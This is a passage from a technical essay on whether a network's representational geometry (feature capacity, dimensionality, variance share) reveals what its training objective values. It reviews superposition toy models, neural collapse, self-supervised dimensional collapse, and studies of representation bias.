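In the top row, the expected loss is 2.45. It would be 5.12 if the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the third, so sharing dimensions cuts the loss by about half.

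The capacities follow the order of the importances, as the third premise implies, but the ratios between capacities depend on the kurtosis. A feature's value to the objective is proportional to the square of its importance, so the most important feature is worth 2.25 times as much as the least important one. It gets 1.9 times as much capacity at a kurtosis of 9 and 3 times as much at a kurtosis of 5. Below a kurtosis of 3, the least important feature gets no capacity and the middle feature gets a full dimension, even though the least important feature is worth 64% as much as the middle one.

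When one feature has an importance of 3 and the other two have an importance of 1, the first feature takes a whole dimension and the other two share what is left. Raising its importance from 3 to 30 doesn't change any feature's capacity. If the other two stay at 1, the first feature's capacity varies only when its importance is between 0.25 and 1.6. Its capacity is 0 below that range and 1 above it.

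A feature's capacity also depends on the importance of the features it competes with. A feature of importance 1 gets 0.67 of a dimension beside features of importance 1.2 and 0.8, but only 0.5 beside features of importance 3 and 1. An auditor who compared the feature's capacity across two networks or layers might mistakenly think its importance had changed.

### Working back from capacity to importance

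The model gives an auditor a better chance than these examples suggest, because the length of a feature's vector carries information that capacity lacks. Rearranging the formula for the best squared length gives

$$v_i = n_i\,\frac{(k-3) + 2/C_i}{k-1}.$$

In the last row of the table, the two lesser features have a squared length of 0.8 and a capacity of 0.5, and the formula correctly gives 0.8 × (6 + 4)/8 = 1. For a feature with a full dimension, the formula reduces to $v_i = n_i$, so it distinguishes an importance of 3 from one of 30. For a feature the network dropped, the length and capacity are zero, and the auditor learns only that its importance was no more than $2\lambda/(k-1)$.

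An auditor learns much less from capacity alone. If a vector has a length of 0.01 and is perpendicular to all the others, the numerator and denominator of its capacity are both 0.01 to the fourth power, so its capacity is 1. The feature barely moves the activation, yet its capacity is as high as that of the most prominent feature in the layer. Such vectors arise naturally when a layer has at least as many dimensions as features, because the features don't have to compete for dimensions. The best network in the quadratic model then gives each feature its own dimension, however little the feature matters, and only the lengths of the vectors differ.

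For features that share dimensions, an auditor who knows the kurtosis can recover relative importance from capacity, because $\lambda$ cancels:

$$\frac{v_i}{v_j} = \frac{(k-3)C_i + 2}{(k-3)C_j + 2}.$$

Capacities of 0.87 and 0.47 imply an importance ratio of 1.5 if the kurtosis is 9, but about 1.27 if the auditor wrongly assumes 5. If features differ in kurtosis, ranking them by capacity can even put their values to the objective in the wrong order. Scherlis and colleagues assume the same distribution for every feature, but their derivation also works if each has its own kurtosis. Suppose other features in the layer fix $\lambda$ at 4/3. A feature with importance 1 and kurtosis 5 then gets a capacity of 0.5, while one with importance 0.75 and kurtosis 9 gets 0.42. Their values to the objective are 4 and 4.5, so the more valuable feature has the smaller capacity.

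The calculation also depends on the task. In the quadratic model, importance is a coefficient in the correct output, and the network has to reproduce that coefficient through the length of the feature's vector. In the networks of Elhage and colleagues, importance is a weight on the reconstruction error, and the correct output is the feature itself. There, a feature with its own dimension has the same capacity and a vector of length about 1 whether its importance is 3 or 30.

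Capacity also depends on the coordinates used. Rotating the activations or rescaling them all by the same factor leaves it unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others can change it. Scherlis and colleagues describe an alternative version that first transforms the activation space so that the feature vectors spread evenly in every direction. This version is unchanged by any invertible linear map and equals ordinary capacity at the optimum of the quadratic model, but it still gives the tiny perpendicular vector a capacity of 1.

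### Equal features with unequal shares

Toy models with ReLU also represent more important features before less important ones, but they don't follow the straight line of the quadratic model. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important and equally rare features and 30 dimensions. The capacities clustered at fractions that correspond to shapes, such as ¾ for a tetrahedron, ⅔ for a triangle, ½ for an opposite pair and ⅖ for a pentagon.

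A network can arrange its features in several shapes at once. If it represents five identical features in three dimensions, three of them can form a triangle in a plane, with capacity ⅔ each, while the other two form an opposite pair along the remaining axis, with capacity ½ each. An equal split would give each feature ⅗. All five features have the same value to the objective, so the difference in their capacities comes only from the geometry.

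Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, explain how such differences arise. They prove that if the capacities add up to the full number of dimensions, the features fall into groups that occupy perpendicular subspaces. Within a group,

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^2}{\lambda_g},$$

where $\lambda_g$ is the total squared length of the group's vectors divided by the number of dimensions they occupy. A triangle of unit vectors has a total of 3 in two dimensions, so $\lambda_g$ is 1.5. An opposite pair has a total of 2 in one dimension, so $\lambda_g$ is 2. Longer vectors therefore have more capacity within a group, but vectors of the same length in different groups can have different capacities. The quadratic model avoids this complication because all the features that share dimensions belong to one large group.

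To check the theory, Ivanov and colleagues ran 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions. The features' capacities added up to nearly the number of dimensions throughout, with a slightly larger shortfall when features were very rare. Every feature had the same importance, so the runs tested the geometry but not how it changes with a feature's importance. The researchers have verified only in toy models that networks use up their capacity in this way.

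When features do differ, the way a network divides its dimensions among them can change gradually at some points and abruptly at others. Elhage and colleagues started with five equal features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, each present in 5% of inputs, and made one of them rarer. At first the other four moved gradually into its space. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution no longer represented it, and the other four formed two opposite pairs. Training often got stuck in a worse arrangement, so they trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. An auditor with a single trained network could not assume that its arrangement was the best one.

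In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), all features have equal importance, but each has its own probability of being present in the data. Even at the lowest loss, some features may have vectors of zero or nearly zero length, depending on the data and the width of the layer. A feature left out of the layer therefore need not have had a low weight in the loss. This is consistent with the third premise, since a feature's frequency contributes to its value.

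Scherlis and colleagues compared their network with the reconstruction network of Elhage and colleagues, in which a feature's capacity stayed close to one half over a wide range of importance. With six features in three dimensions, a feature could still share a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. We therefore can't infer a feature's importance precisely from a capacity of one half.

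### Allocation among the neurons of large models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, apply the same budgeting idea to large networks. They ask how cleanly a single neuron, or unit, captures a feature. Their isolation score $s_r$ takes the neuron most devoted to feature $r$ and divides the variance that the feature contributes by the variance from everything else. The model of the network is that it maximizes

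$$\sum_r w_r \log(1 + s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N,$$

where $w_r$ is the importance of the feature (here a number, not a vector), $N$ is the number of neurons and $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a noisy signal brings more benefit than purifying one that is already clean. At the optimum, all features with any isolation have the same marginal benefit, $w_r/(1+s_r)$. If $c$ is that common figure, then

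$$s_r = \frac{w_r}{c} - 1$$

for features more important than $c$, and zero for the rest.

Isolation, like capacity in the quadratic model, is zero up to a cutoff and then rises linearly with importance, but it has no ceiling at 1. With a total budget of 10 and importances of 3, 1 and 1, the scores are 6.8, 1.6 and 1.6. If the first importance rises to 30, that feature gets the whole budget and the other two get nothing. A large difference in importance would therefore show up in isolation, even though it might not show up in capacity. However, isolation measures only how clean a feature's best neuron is, so a feature with a score of zero may still be present in the layer, spread over many neurons.

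Dravid and colleagues assume that importance falls off as a power of a feature's rank, $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1. The number of cleanly isolated features should then grow as $N^{1/\beta}$, more slowly than the number of neurons, $N$. To test this, they counted neurons whose activity closely matched that of a neuron in an independently trained network. They used language models with about 100 million to 30 billion weights and vision models with up to 5 billion. The count grew as $N$ raised to a power of about 0.5 to 0.7, a trend that untrained networks did not show.

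These shared neurons also help reduce the loss. When the researchers switched off 2,672 of them in a model with 36,864 neurons, its predictions worsened much more than when they switched off the same number of other neurons from the same layers. This is some evidence that in large networks, the cleanest neurons go to valuable features. It is weaker evidence for the exact rule, because the theory doesn't fix $\beta$ and so allows any exponent below 1. The growth curves don't include a separate measurement of each feature's importance, which in this theory combines frequency, predictive power and relevance to the task. Dravid and colleagues also haven't derived the allocation from how training adjusts the weights.

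### From toy features to real concepts

Elhage and colleagues consider it very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities involved in discussions of capacity. They caution that the quantity defined by Scherlis and colleagues describes only the geometry of the feature vectors, not how later layers read a feature, how accurately it can be reconstructed, whether the network uses it, or how much information the layer can carry.

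Capacity alone does not determine how accurately a feature can be recovered. The two features that share one dimension each have a capacity of one half. The ReLU readout explains 95% of each feature's variance if each is present in 5% of inputs, but 57% if each is present in 30%. The best linear readout explains 50% in both cases. A more serious problem for an audit is that capacity does not show whether the network uses a feature. In a toy model, the loss depends directly on every feature, whereas a real layer may contain features that later layers ignore.

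The allocation rule also assumes a known list of features. Capacity compares each feature's vector with all the others, so an error in the list changes the result. If two features form an opposite pair and an auditor overlooks one, the other will appear to have a capacity of 1 instead of one half. If the auditor lists a feature twice, its measured capacity will fall from 1 to one half. In a trained network, researchers have to estimate the list, often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks activations down into a few active directions from a large learned set. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders can split one feature into several, merge others, and give different results from one fit to the next.

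Real features are rarely independent either. In the quadratic model, the loss separates into one term per feature because the features are independent. When Elhage and colleagues made features always occur together, the networks tended to place them at right angles where there was room. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. A feature's share can therefore depend on which other features occur with it. When two linked features had room for only one direction, the network stored their sum and lost their difference. Gender and profession are correlated in biographies, and the size of a direction that combined them could not be attributed to either one alone.

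Finally, the toy models assume that each feature needs only one direction, while concepts such as motion or location can span many. One could treat such a concept as a group of features and add up their capacities, but the total would depend heavily on how many separate features are important enough to receive any capacity. If, in the earlier case with importances of 30, 1 and 1, the first feature is one concept and the other two together make up another, each concept gets exactly one dimension, although the first counts 450 times as much in the objective.

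## What a training objective fixes in the geometry and what it leaves open

Features in toy models compete for a handful of dimensions, but a layer in a real network often has far more dimensions than its task needs. The third premise therefore needs to be tested more directly, by changing the objective and checking whether the number of dimensions devoted to a concept changes too. The clearest results come from classifiers.

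### Classifiers and neural collapse

The last layer of a classifier has one weight vector $w_k$ for each of its $K$ classes. It scores class $k$ as $w_k^\top h$, where $h$ is the activation, and converts the scores into probabilities. Training can continue after the network gets every training example right, because the loss still falls as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) studied this late phase in three kinds of network on seven datasets, and found a pattern it called neural collapse. All the activations for a class gather at the class mean. The $K$ means are equally far from their common centre, and the angles between them, measured from that centre, are equal and as wide as possible. The cosine of each angle is $-1/(K-1)$, so three means form an equilateral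 triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron.

$K$ points can span at most $K-1$ dimensions around their centre, and this arrangement uses all of them equally. The dimension of the class means' linear span, their participation ratio and the guarding rank of the class label against linear probes are therefore all $K-1$. Only intrinsic dimension differs, because isolated points have dimension 0.

Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, explain the pattern with a simplified model. They assume that the earlier layers can place each activation anywhere, and they minimize the average loss with separate limits on the average squared length of the activations and of the weight vectors. The limits stand in for weight decay, a penalty on large weights that developers often add to the loss. They proved that if the classes have equal numbers of examples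 and the layer has at least $K-1$ dimensions, every best solution has the collapsed arrangement. But neural collapse doesn't occur if the limit on the activations uses any power of their coordinates other than the square.

The number of dimensions therefore shows how many classes the loss distinguishes, but not how important each distinction is. A property with more labels gets more dimensions regardless of its importance, as with drug allergies and billing codes. Multiplying the whole loss by ten would not change the model's best solution.

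Under neural collapse, a property that the labels don't record takes up no dimensions in the last layer at the end of training. For example, once all the activations for cars have gathered at one point, a car's colour accounts for none of the variance. Earlier layers may still encode the colour.

### When rare classes merge

Fang and colleagues then gave each class in one group $n_A$ examples and each class in a rarer group $n_B$. As $n_A/n_B$ rises, the angles between the weight vectors of the rare classes shrink. Fang and colleagues found numerically that above a certain finite ratio these vectors become identical, and the network gives all the rare classes the same probability whatever the input. They call this minority collapse. They also proved that the differences between the vectors vanish as the ratio goes to infinity.

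The same thing happened in real networks. Fang and colleagues trained two types of image classifier on two datasets with ten classes each, and reduced the number of examples in three, five or seven of the classes. The angles between the rare classes' vectors fell to zero once the imbalance was large enough, and in a direct comparison the model predicted the threshold closely. In another test, each rare class had only five or six examples throughout, and the networks did worse on new images from those classes when the common classes had 1,000 times as many examples.

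In this case, the geometry shows that the rare classes are neglected. With seven common and three rare classes, the weight vectors of the rare classes merge into one, leaving eight distinct vectors instead of ten. These span at most seven dimensions around their centre instead of nine. In the model, the mean activations of the rare classes merge too, because separating them no longer lowers the loss. An auditor who expected nine dimensions would find two missing and could trace them to the three rare classes.

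The rare classes merged because the weights and activations were limited in size, not because the layer ran out of dimensions. Such layers usually have tens or hundreds of times as many units as there are classes. Telling the rare classes apart would have used some of the permitted size, and the network could lower the average loss more by using it for the common classes. When Fang and colleagues tightened the limits on size, the rare classes merged at a lower ratio.

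The geometry does not show whether a low weight or a low frequency caused the neglect. In the model, the number of examples in a class only multiplies the loss on that class, and a weight would do the same, as in the formula for a concept's value. So a class with 5,000 examples and a weight of 0.01 would have the same geometry as one with 50 examples and a weight of 1. An auditor could tell them apart by counting the examples in the training data.

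A count of dimensions would also show the neglect of rare classes later than the angles between class vectors would. Below the threshold, the rare classes' vectors are already closer together than those of the common classes, but they still point in different directions, so the exact dimension count is still nine.

### Regression with and without weight decay

Many networks predict numbers instead of classes. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (Dong, Adhikari and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that learn to control simulated robots by imitating expert demonstrations. Each network receives the positions and speeds of a robot's joints and predicts the torque to apply at each one. The paper uses TwoNN, the estimator based on two neighbour distances, to compare the intrinsic dimension of the last layer's activations with that of the targets, the torques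 the network is trained to predict. In the five main robot tasks, the targets had estimated dimensions between 2 and 7.4, low enough for TwoNN to work fairly well.

The objective didn't fix the dimension of the activations, which varied among networks trained on the same targets. With little or no weight decay, the activations had a higher dimension than the targets, and with stronger weight decay they had a lower one. In one task with two target numbers and another with three, the activations of some networks lay along a one-dimensional curve. For a third robot, raising the weight decay by 0.0002 could be enough to push the activations' dimension below that of the targets.

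A simplified model shows why. As in the model of minority collapse, the activations can take any values, and the loss includes penalties on the squared activations and the squared weights that read them out. Suppose that the network stores a target $y$ as $h = ay$ and reads it out with weight $b$, so its output is $ab$ times the target. Let $v$ be the target's variance, $s = ab$, and $c$ the product of the two penalty strengths. The smallest penalty for a given $s$ is $s\sqrt{cv}$, so the best network minimizes

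$$\tfrac12 v(1-s)^2 + s\sqrt{cv}.$$

The solution is $s = 1 - \sqrt{c/v}$, or zero if the variance is no larger than $c$. For three uncorrelated targets with variances of 4, 1 and 0.16, the results are:

| Penalty $c$ | Fraction of each target reproduced | Dimensions used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | Anywhere from 3 to the width of the layer |
| 0.01 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.75, 0.50, 0 | 2 |
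| 1 | 0.50, 0, 0 | 1 |

With no penalty, the activations can vary in any direction that the readout weights map to zero, so they can use every dimension of the layer without changing the output. Dong and colleagues proved that even a vanishingly small penalty eliminates this variation and leaves as many dimensions as there are independent targets. A larger penalty then removes targets from the activations, starting with the one that varies least.

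Losing a target raises the squared-error loss by half its variance, so the dimensions in the table disappear in order of value. This supports the third premise, but the order can change if the targets also have different weights in the loss. A target with weight 2 and variance 1 has the same value as one with weight 1 and variance 2. But at $c = 3$ the best network represents only the first, because a target that varies less needs smaller activations and weights. Whether the network represents a target depends on the benefit relative to the size of the activations and weights it needs, and value measures only the benefit.

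Dong and colleagues found that networks whose activations had a lower dimension than the targets did badly on new data. With few examples or noisy targets, the best networks had activations of about the same dimension as the targets. With plenty of clean data, networks with higher-dimensional activations tended to have lower error. These findings are correlational, since weight decay and the other settings that change the dimension may also affect performance in other ways.

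### Objectives without labels

Self-supervised objectives don't use human labels, so no list of classes or targets sets the number of dimensions. A common method makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains the network to give both copies similar activations. Contrastive methods also push the activations of different images apart, so one might expect the activations to fill the available space.

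In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) found otherwise. They trained a standard contrastive network whose output was 128 numbers, and several directions in its output had almost no variance. This is called dimensional collapse, and they identified two causes. The first comes from the objective. In a network with a single linear layer, the weights $W$ change during training according to

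$$\frac{dW}{dt} = W\,(\Sigma_{\text{images}} - \Sigma_{\text{copies}}),$$

where the first matrix describes how different images vary and the second describes how copies of the same image vary. A direction shrinks away if copies differ along it more than images do. If the developers change colours drastically when they make the copies, the network learns to discard colour, and the missing dimension correctly shows that the objective gives colour no value.

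The second cause is uneven growth during training, which does not depend on what the objective rewards. In a network with two linear layers, each direction grows at a rate that depends on its current strength, so weak directions fall far behind strong ones. The output can therefore occupy few dimensions even if the copies barely differ and the objective would reward using more. An auditor who found a direction missing could not tell from the geometry alone which cause was responsible.

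The layer that the auditor measures also matters. Developers often train with a small extra network, called a projector, between the representation they want and the loss, then discard it afterwards. Jing and colleagues found that the representation collapsed without a projector but not with one. According to *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), methods vary in how much collapse they show after the projector, but show none before it. The objective applies directly to the projector's output, so the layer closest to the loss can have fewer dimensions than the layer people later use.

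Some self-supervised objectives reward dimensionality itself. *Matrix Information Theory for Self-Supervised Learning* (Zhang, Tan et al., 2024) shows that a family of these losses pushes the covariance matrix of the outputs towards a multiple of the identity matrix, so that the outputs have equal variance in every direction. The paper also derives an exact relation between this kind of loss and effective rank. A high effective rank in such a network shows that training achieved the spread that the loss rewards, but not that any particular concept was valuable.

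Other researchers have asked whether dimension predicts how useful a representation is, and their answers appear to conflict. *IDEST* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) estimates intrinsic dimension from a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects all the points. On a $d$-dimensional set of $n$ points, the tree's total length grows roughly as $n^{(d-1)/d}$. If quadrupling the number of points doubles the length, the exponent is one half and the dimension is 2. Across 33 pretrained vision models, those with lower estimates tended to classify images more accurately with a linear probe (rank correlation about −0.8). The pattern held for several types of self-supervised objective.

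In contrast, *LDREG* (Huang, Campello and colleagues, 2024) improved several self-supervised methods by adding a loss term that raises the intrinsic dimension around each training example. The paper also showed that a representation can spread over many dimensions globally while collapsing to few locally. The improvement is compatible with the earlier result, which compared finished models instead of changing how a method was trained, and used a different estimator. Together, the results mean that a higher or lower dimension can't be judged good or bad without knowing how the network was trained and which measure was used.

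*Extending and Analyzing Self-Supervised Learning Across Domains* (Wallace and Hariharan, 2020) tested an intuition close to the third premise by training networks on 16 image datasets with different self-supervised tasks. One task was to identify which of four ways an image had been rotated. Another, instance discrimination, was to distinguish every image from every other. Wallace and Hariharan expected the four-way task to give a compact representation and instance discrimination to use all the available dimensions. With 256-dimensional activations, the two tasks needed almost the same number of principal components to explain a given share of the variance. In larger versions of the activations, with thousands of dimensions, the rotation task produced a much higher dimension than instance discrimination.

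Neural collapse would have led to three dimensions for four rotations. The result probably differed because Wallace and Hariharan used no weight decay and stopped training on the rotation task when accuracy reached 98%, before the phase in which collapse occurs. They also measured the activations on new images. Nothing in this set-up forced the network to discard variation that the four labels didn't need.

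These studies of self-supervised networks all measure the total dimension of the representation, so they can't show how many dimensions any one concept has. The contents can change even if the total doesn't. When Wallace and Hariharan looked up the nearest neighbours of a bird photograph in the rotation network, they found birds in the same pose but of completely different colours. Pose helps to identify a rotation and colour doesn't, so the objective had affected which properties the network kept, an effect that the total dimension would not have revealed.

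### One function, many representations

All these results raise the question of how much freedom a network has to represent things differently while it does the same job. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, answered it exactly for networks with two linear layers. Such a network computes

$$\hat y = W_2 W_1 x,$$

and its hidden activation is $h = W_1 x$. The loss depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, so any two matrices with the right product do equally well.

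A small example shows how far apart the representations can be. Let the input consist of three uncorrelated numbers, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, each with variance 1. The correct outputs are $4x_1$ and $x_2$, and $x_3$ is irrelevant. With half the squared error as the loss, losing $x_1$ would cost 8, losing $x_2$ would cost 0.5 and losing $x_3$ would cost nothing. One way to factor the required matrix is

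$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and another is

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4&0&0\\0&0.1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&10&0\\0&0&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

In each case, the right-hand matrix produces the hidden activation and the one before it reads the activation out. The hidden activation is $(2x_1, x_2, 0)$ in the first network and $(x_1, 10x_2, 50x_3)$ in the second. Both networks give the same output for every possible input:

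| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden variance from $x_1$ (value 8) | 4 | 1 |
| Hidden variance from $x_2$ (value 0.5) | 1 | 100 |
| Hidden variance from $x_3$ (value 0) | 0 | 2,500 |
| Dimensions used | 2 | 3 |

An auditor who judged importance by variance would rank the inputs correctly in the first network but in reverse order in the second, where the irrelevant input accounts for 96% of the variance. Part of the difference between the networks is a change of coordinates, like those that alter erasure counts. The second network also carries an extra signal that the readout ignores, which adds a dimension under any linear measure.

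Braun and colleagues described the complete set of such solutions and found that the hidden activations can take almost any form. In one example, they chose weights that solve a task about a hierarchy of items but arrange the items in activation space in the outline of an elephant, so the similarities between the items' activations don't reflect the hierarchy.

They next asked what would rule out such solutions. Good performance on new data doesn't, because the output for any new input also depends only on the product $W_2W_1$. Robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't either, for the same reason. If every input number has random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected loss rises by

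$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2,$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The two networks in the example have the same product and suffer equally.

Noise in the weights is different. Random changes to $W_2$ do more damage when the activations are large, because they multiply the activations. Random changes to $W_1$ do more damage when the readout weights are large, because these amplify the resulting errors. If the two kinds of noise are scaled suitably, the expected loss rises in proportion to

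$$\mathbb{E}\lVert h\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$$

plus a constant. This comes to 5 + 5 = 10 for the first network and 2,601 + 16 = 2,617 for the second.

No network that computes this function can do better than 10. Suppose it stores $x_1$ as $ax_1$ and reads it out with weight $b$, so that $ab = 4$. Then

$$a^2 + b^2 = (a-b)^2 + 2ab \ge 8,$$

and the minimum occurs only when $a$ and $b$ are both 2 (or both −2). By the same argument, $x_2$ needs a weight of 1 in each layer and costs 2. Any weight on $x_3$ would add to the cost without helping, so it gets none. Braun and colleagues proved the general version, in which the solutions most robust to noise in the weights are unique apart from rotations and reflections of the activation space. All distances between activations are therefore fixed by the training data.

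Weight decay gives the same result in this example because the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. With other inputs, the solution with the smallest weights is still unique up to rotation, but its geometry reflects the statistics of the inputs as well as the task. A concept that varies more in the data could take up more of the variance for reasons unrelated to its value.

Even in the first network, the number of dimensions reveals little about value. The objective values $x_1$ sixteen times as much as $x_2$, yet each takes one dimension. The difference appears in their variances, 4 and 1, which are proportional to the square roots of their values. Counting dimensions would separate the useful inputs from the useless one but not rank the useful ones.

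Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in nonlinear networks. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits, starting from small weights. They then altered its hidden activations for 1,024 images to form a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label for any training image. Other changes preserve the output exactly, such as adding hidden units with outgoing weights of zero. These units can respond to anything, so they can add dimensions for any concept, even one that is useless to the objective. When the researchers added noise to the weights, networks with these extra units, or with duplicated or rescaled ones, got worse faster than the original.

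These results concern which solutions exist, not how training finds one, so ordinary training may never produce an elephant. Braun and colleagues note that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, seems to favour some solutions over others even without an explicit penalty. Inferring the objective from the geometry therefore depends on this preference as well as on the loss.

### The pressures that make geometry informative

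Ordinary training does include some noise in the weights, because each update uses only a small batch of examples. Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, approximated this effect by adding random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the readout weights. Averaged over the noise, the loss gains a penalty proportional to

$$\sigma^2 \sum_{\text{examples}} \lVert h\rVert^2.$$

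Any part of the activation that the readout doesn't use adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training should remove it. Adding noise to the weights of a seven-layer network during training made the estimated dimension within each class fall further across the layers, as the theory predicts. ReLU weakens the effect because activations that can't be negative sometimes need extra components that the readout doesn't use.

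In their other tests, doubling the number of units in each layer barely changed the dimension within each class. Training a network on a dataset with 100 classes instead of 10 didn't raise it significantly either. This is consistent with neural collapse, which concerns the differences between classes and predicts that they would span 99 dimensions instead of 9. A tenfold increase in the number of classes a network is trained to distinguish can therefore greatly change the dimension between classes while barely changing the dimension within them.

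A layer that is too narrow for the task constrains the geometry in a different way. If the network in the example had only one hidden unit, it could not compute both outputs. It would do best to keep $x_1$ and drop $x_2$, for a loss of 0.5 instead of 8. The geometry would then show that $x_1$ matters more to the loss, but it would look the same if dropping $x_1$ gave a loss of 0.6 or 8,000. A narrow layer would also leave the scale of the activation open, since the network could double the activation and halve the readout weight. Fixing the scale would still require weight decay or noise.

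Dong and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, and greater depth can also reduce the dimension of the activations, even with little or no weight decay. If all these pressures are too weak, the network can keep dimensions that the objective doesn't reward, and if they are too strong, it loses dimensions that the objective does reward. A concept missing from a heavily regularized network may therefore be one that the objective rewards strongly, and it could survive in a lightly regularized network trained on the same data with the same loss.

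Comparing the dimensionality of concepts within one layer is safer than comparing it between networks, because the same penalties apply throughout a layer. Even within a layer, differences in dimensionality reflect what the objective values only if the concepts are about equally hard to represent and training gets close to the best solution. Trained networks can represent equally useful features very unequally, which suggests that training often doesn't get that close.

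## Frequency, difficulty and learning order

The fourth premise is that little besides value affects how much room a concept takes up, or that researchers can control for whatever else does. A direct test is to train a network on two concepts that the objective values equally and compare their sizes. Andrew Lampinen, Stephanie Chan and Katherine Hermann ran such tests in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, using variance share to measure size.

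### Two features of equal value

They trained a network with four hidden layers on lists of 32 zeros and ones (an appendix gives the length as 64). One output was trained to match an easy feature, the value of a single input. The other was trained to match a hard feature, the parity of four other inputs, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. Parity is hard because changing any one of the four inputs flips the answer, so no input is informative by itself. The rest of the list was noise. In the main runs the easy input appeared in four copies, to match the number of inputs that determine the hard feature, but this made little difference.

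The objective valued the two features equally. Each had its own output, each answer was correct half the time, and neither feature helped to predict the other. Without one of the features, the best a network could do on that output was to give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69. The trained network got both features right on every test example, with losses close to zero, so removing either feature would have raised the loss by about 0.69.

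Even so, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%, according to Lampinen and colleagues' 2025 account of the experiment. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had fully learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

The network used both signals. By pushing activations along the line between a feature's two average activations, the researchers could flip the network's answer on that feature for every test example without changing its answer on the other. The hard feature needed a smaller push. A weak signal can affect the output as much as a strong one if the next layer applies larger weights to it, which is part of the freedom that Braun and colleagues described.

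Learning order accounts for some of the gap. Networks usually learn simple features first, and features learned first tend to explain more variance. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature alone before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

The other cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, each with its own intermediate steps. The simplest case is the parity of two inputs, $X$ and $Y$, also known as XOR. One method computes "at least one is 1" and "both are 1", then subtracts the second from the first. Another computes "only $X$ is 1" and "only $Y$ is 1", then adds them:

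| $X$, $Y$ | Parity | Activation, subtracting method | Activation, adding method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The activations span two dimensions, and the parity label explains only a third of their variance. The other two thirds come from intermediate steps that the network needs but the label does not predict. By contrast, an easy feature stored along one direction explains all of the variance it creates.

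Lampinen, Chan and Hermann counted such intermediate steps by giving each of the 16 combinations of the four relevant inputs its own label and measuring how much variance the 16 labels explained together. A large gap between the easy and hard features remained when the network had learned both at once. The gap vanished when the network had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance. Learning the hard feature first did not close the gap unless the intermediate steps were also counted.

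Computing parity is a different task from copying an input, and Lampinen and colleagues accept that the difference in variance reflects this. One could therefore argue that the difference isn't a bias. But an auditor who took variance as a sign of value would still conclude that the objective valued the easy feature about ten times as much as the hard one.

### Thin variance over more directions

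A feature can account for little variance and still occupy many dimensions. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a hard feature's variance tends to be spread across more dimensions because the feature can be computed in different ways. The average activations for 16 input combinations can span up to 15 dimensions, while those for a yes/no input span one.

Suppose an easy feature accounts for 50% of a layer's variance, all along one direction, and the signals that serve a hard feature account for 15%, spread evenly over ten directions. The easy feature is more than three times as large by variance, but the hard feature is ten times as large by participation ratio. Both have a guarding rank of 1 against linear probes, because both are yes/no labels. The three measures therefore rank the two features differently, even though both features could have the same value under the training objective.

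In another test in the 2024 paper, the researchers kept only the top principal components of the last hidden layer. With two components, the network's output was still perfectly accurate for the easy feature, but it was at chance for the hard one until they kept at least four. Principal components are ordered by variance, so this shows how far down the order the hard feature sits, not how many dimensions it takes up. In networks trained on more easy features, the hard feature moved down by about one component for each easy feature added.

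Probes for hard features relied on fewer units than probes for easy features, so an auditor who counted units would probably rank easy features above hard ones.

### Output position, architecture and reversals

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, show similar effects. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained them to read a string of letters and answer eight yes/no questions about different parts of it, such as whether a part matched "A, B, C" exactly. Just before the output, simpler features again explained more variance. Features that the network had to report earlier also explained more variance, even though the researchers shuffled the order of the questions between datasets and the order does not affect a feature's value.

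The ranking can change from layer to layer. In the encoder, the half of the transformer that reads the string, features that involved more letters tended to explain more variance, and output position hardly mattered. In other transformers, trained to classify strings of nested brackets, nesting depth explained the most variance at the end of the encoder, but the type of the first bracket explained the most near the output.

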